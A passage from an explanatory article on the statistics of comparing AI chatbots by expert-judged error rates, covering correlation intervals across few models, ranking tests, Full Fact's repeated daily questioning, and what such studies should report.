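*Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a small labelled set to estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity, then including both in the significance test. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model could replace one human reviewer. It swaps one person's label on each item for the model's and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough, but each needs at least three human labels. With standard prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

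Omar and colleagues recommend their test of a replacement for human reviewers only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The five experts who judged health claims from Reddit reached 0.12, so the test would not be suitable for claims like those.

### Why eight models are too few

Colelough and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between hallucination rates and usefulness across eight models. To put an interval around a correlation *r*, statisticians first convert it to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a scale on which the error is roughly the same size whatever the value of *r*. Without its minus sign, the correlation becomes about 0.90. For a rank correlation, the standard error on this scale is about √(1.06/(number of models − 3)), or 0.46, so the interval runs from about −0.01 to 1.80. Converted back, with the minus sign restored, the interval is −0.95 to +0.01, so the data are consistent with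 anything from a nearly perfect match between the two rankings to no relation at all.

The formula includes the number of models but not the number of answers. With 80% power, detecting that an ordinary correlation differs from zero takes about this many models:

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

A rank correlation usually needs one or two more models, or a few more in the last row. These numbers are minimums, because showing that a correlation isn't zero is much easier than showing that it is strong. A study of 29 models that found a correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.73. The correlation of 0.66 between benchmark scores and accuracy across 106 models, reported earlier, has an interval of about 0.54 to 0.76, which is narrow enough to be useful.

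A comparison of two rankings can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with only four models, as in the radiation oncology study mentioned earlier. Four models have 24 possible orders, so even identical rankings have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. With five models, identical rankings give 0.017, but a single swap between neighbours raises that to 0.083.

A researcher with 3,200 reviews to allocate could spread them over eight models with 400 answers each or 32 models with 100 each. Under the assumptions in the attenuation example, with a true correlation of 0.8, the first study would detect the correlation 58% of the time and the second 98%, even though the second measures each model less precisely. Even if experts reviewed enough answers to remove all noise from the eight models' error rates, the first study would detect the correlation only 69% of the time.

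The count of models should include only those that are reasonably independent. Three sizes of one company's model, or one model at three reasoning settings, tend to share strengths and weaknesses, much as claims in one answer do. Adding old, weak models is an easy way to reach 29, but a hospital choosing among four or five leading models would learn more from comparing those models' error rates directly.

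### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, collected many answers by putting the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. This was the first phase of its benchmark, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the responses with benchmark answers and scored them by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

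Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current. Several also described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and one stopped answering coherently.

Daily repetition is a good way to measure consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes. For example, one chatbot could always get the same 11 questions right and the other 11 wrong, while another has an even chance of getting each question right each day. Both have an error rate of 50%, and it would take repeated testing, such as ten weeks of daily answers, to tell them apart. Asking the second chatbot again may reveal a mistake to a user, but the first will repeat it.

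Repeating a question over several weeks can also show when a chatbot's accuracy changes. If its answers are right for five weeks and then wrong for five, the chatbot has probably been updated, or the rules have changed and it still gives the old answer. Scattered mistakes look more like randomness in how the chatbot writes its answers.

However, the 1,540 answers per chatbot from ten weeks of daily testing cover only 22 questions. If a chatbot is wrong about voter ID on Monday and again on Tuesday, the second error is little evidence of how it would do on pensions. In Miller's framework, repeating questions reduces the randomness within each question but not the randomness from which questions the test includes. Under the assumptions of one of Miller's examples, a test of 22 questions asked 70 times each could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 20 percentage points between two models,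 while 1,540 different questions asked once each could detect a gap of about five. The 22 questions are also not a random sample of what people ask, so even the 20-point figure is optimistic.

A hospital's experts need about as much time to review a second answer to the same question as to review an answer to a new one. In another of Miller's examples, where answers are scored right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. New questions are therefore a better use of that time unless the hospital wants to measure consistency. A small set of repeats, perhaps 20 questions asked five times each, could run alongside the main review.

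### What a study should report

A study that compares models by expert error counts should report:

- how many questions, answers, claims and reviewers it had for each model, and whether every model answered the same questions
- an interval for each error rate that suits small samples and allows for claims from the same answer
- the difference between each pair of models, with its own interval, and how many pairs the researchers tested
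- the smallest difference the study was designed to detect, chosen before the review began
- how many answers two experts read independently, and their original labels
- for estimates that use a checker, how the researchers chose the experts' subset and how well the checker predicted expert labels for each model
- for a correlation with another ranking, how the researchers chose the models, how many are versions of one another, and the interval around the result
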